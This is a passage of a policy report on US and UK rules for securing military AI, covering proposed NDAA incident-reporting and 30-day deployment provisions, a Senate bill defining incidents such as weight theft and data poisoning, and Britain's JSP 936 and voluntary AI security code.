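Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh better security against the cost of slowing AI development. Basumallik and colleagues doubt that it will weigh them evenly, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared in his January 2026 AI strategy that "speed wins". Kraus (2026) was more hopeful in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. He noted that Hegseth had included secure use in his definition of responsible AI, and thought Congress and the Pentagon appeared to agree about cybersecurity. The suspension of CMMC's second phase in July supports the doubts more than Kraus's optimism, although the review may yet produce a simpler scheme that checks the same things.

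### Incident reporting and 30-day deployment

In 2026 the House of Representatives worked on two further proposals for the defence act for fiscal year 2027. The first would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* defines incidents to include failures that could foreseeably have caused serious harm, even if they didn't. If a drone unit discovered that a certain paint pattern hid trucks from its model, a report could warn every other unit using the same model.

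For some incidents and vulnerabilities, the Pentagon would have to write a correction plan and confirm the fixes were in place before anyone continued to use the system in operations. The bill would also protect people who report in good faith, including employees of subcontractors at any level. A worker at the labelling company could therefore report altered labels directly, even if her employer had no agreement with the Pentagon.

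The second proposal aims to make new AI systems available on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. The description of those platforms fits GenAI.mil. The 30 days would include security reviews, test attacks and supplier checks, though officials could reuse evidence from earlier approvals. The framework would also have to be consistent with the policy and supplier requirements that Congress ordered in 2025. If those were still unwritten, the Pentagon would have a target for speed without the security rules that should accompany it. Suppliers could give testers more time by providing a copy before the public release, when the 30 days start.

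A separate Senate bill is more specific about attacks. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June, counts stolen weights, poisoned training data and altered safety filters as incidents. It also counts tampering with the documents a model retrieves or the mechanism that updates it. The House definition depends more on what goes wrong, so it would cover failures with no known cause. The two would complement each other, because the Senate bill would cover thefts of weights, which may cause no visible failure until an enemy uses them.

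Neither House proposal had become law by late November. The House Armed Services Committee approved a bill containing both on 4 June, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The full House passed its version, which still included incident reporting, by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed on 14 July. Democrats objected to the handling of the war with Iran and the size of the budget, not to the AI provisions.

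According to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), the November elections then put Democrats on course to control both chambers, which left the bill's future uncertain. Congress was still negotiating the final version on 28 November, when Huber urged it to examine the strategy behind the spending (*Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*, 2026).

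### The British rules

Britain has a binding rulebook for military AI, JSP 936, and a separate, voluntary code on AI security. In November 2024, the Ministry of Defence published the first part of JSP 936, a directive that its staff and the armed forces must follow when they develop, buy or use AI. The directive covers safety, ethics and law as well as security, and it binds a supplier only where a contract includes its requirements.

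The UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, is closer in subject to the American sections. Its 13 principles range from secure design to the disposal of data and models, and they apply to both civilian and military suppliers. The code is voluntary, although it uses "shall" for its firmest provisions. The Ministry of Defence could make those provisions binding on its suppliers by writing them into contracts. The Pentagon can also set requirements by contract while its procurement rule is unfinished. For now, AI suppliers in both countries have to look mainly to their contracts to find out which protections they must provide.
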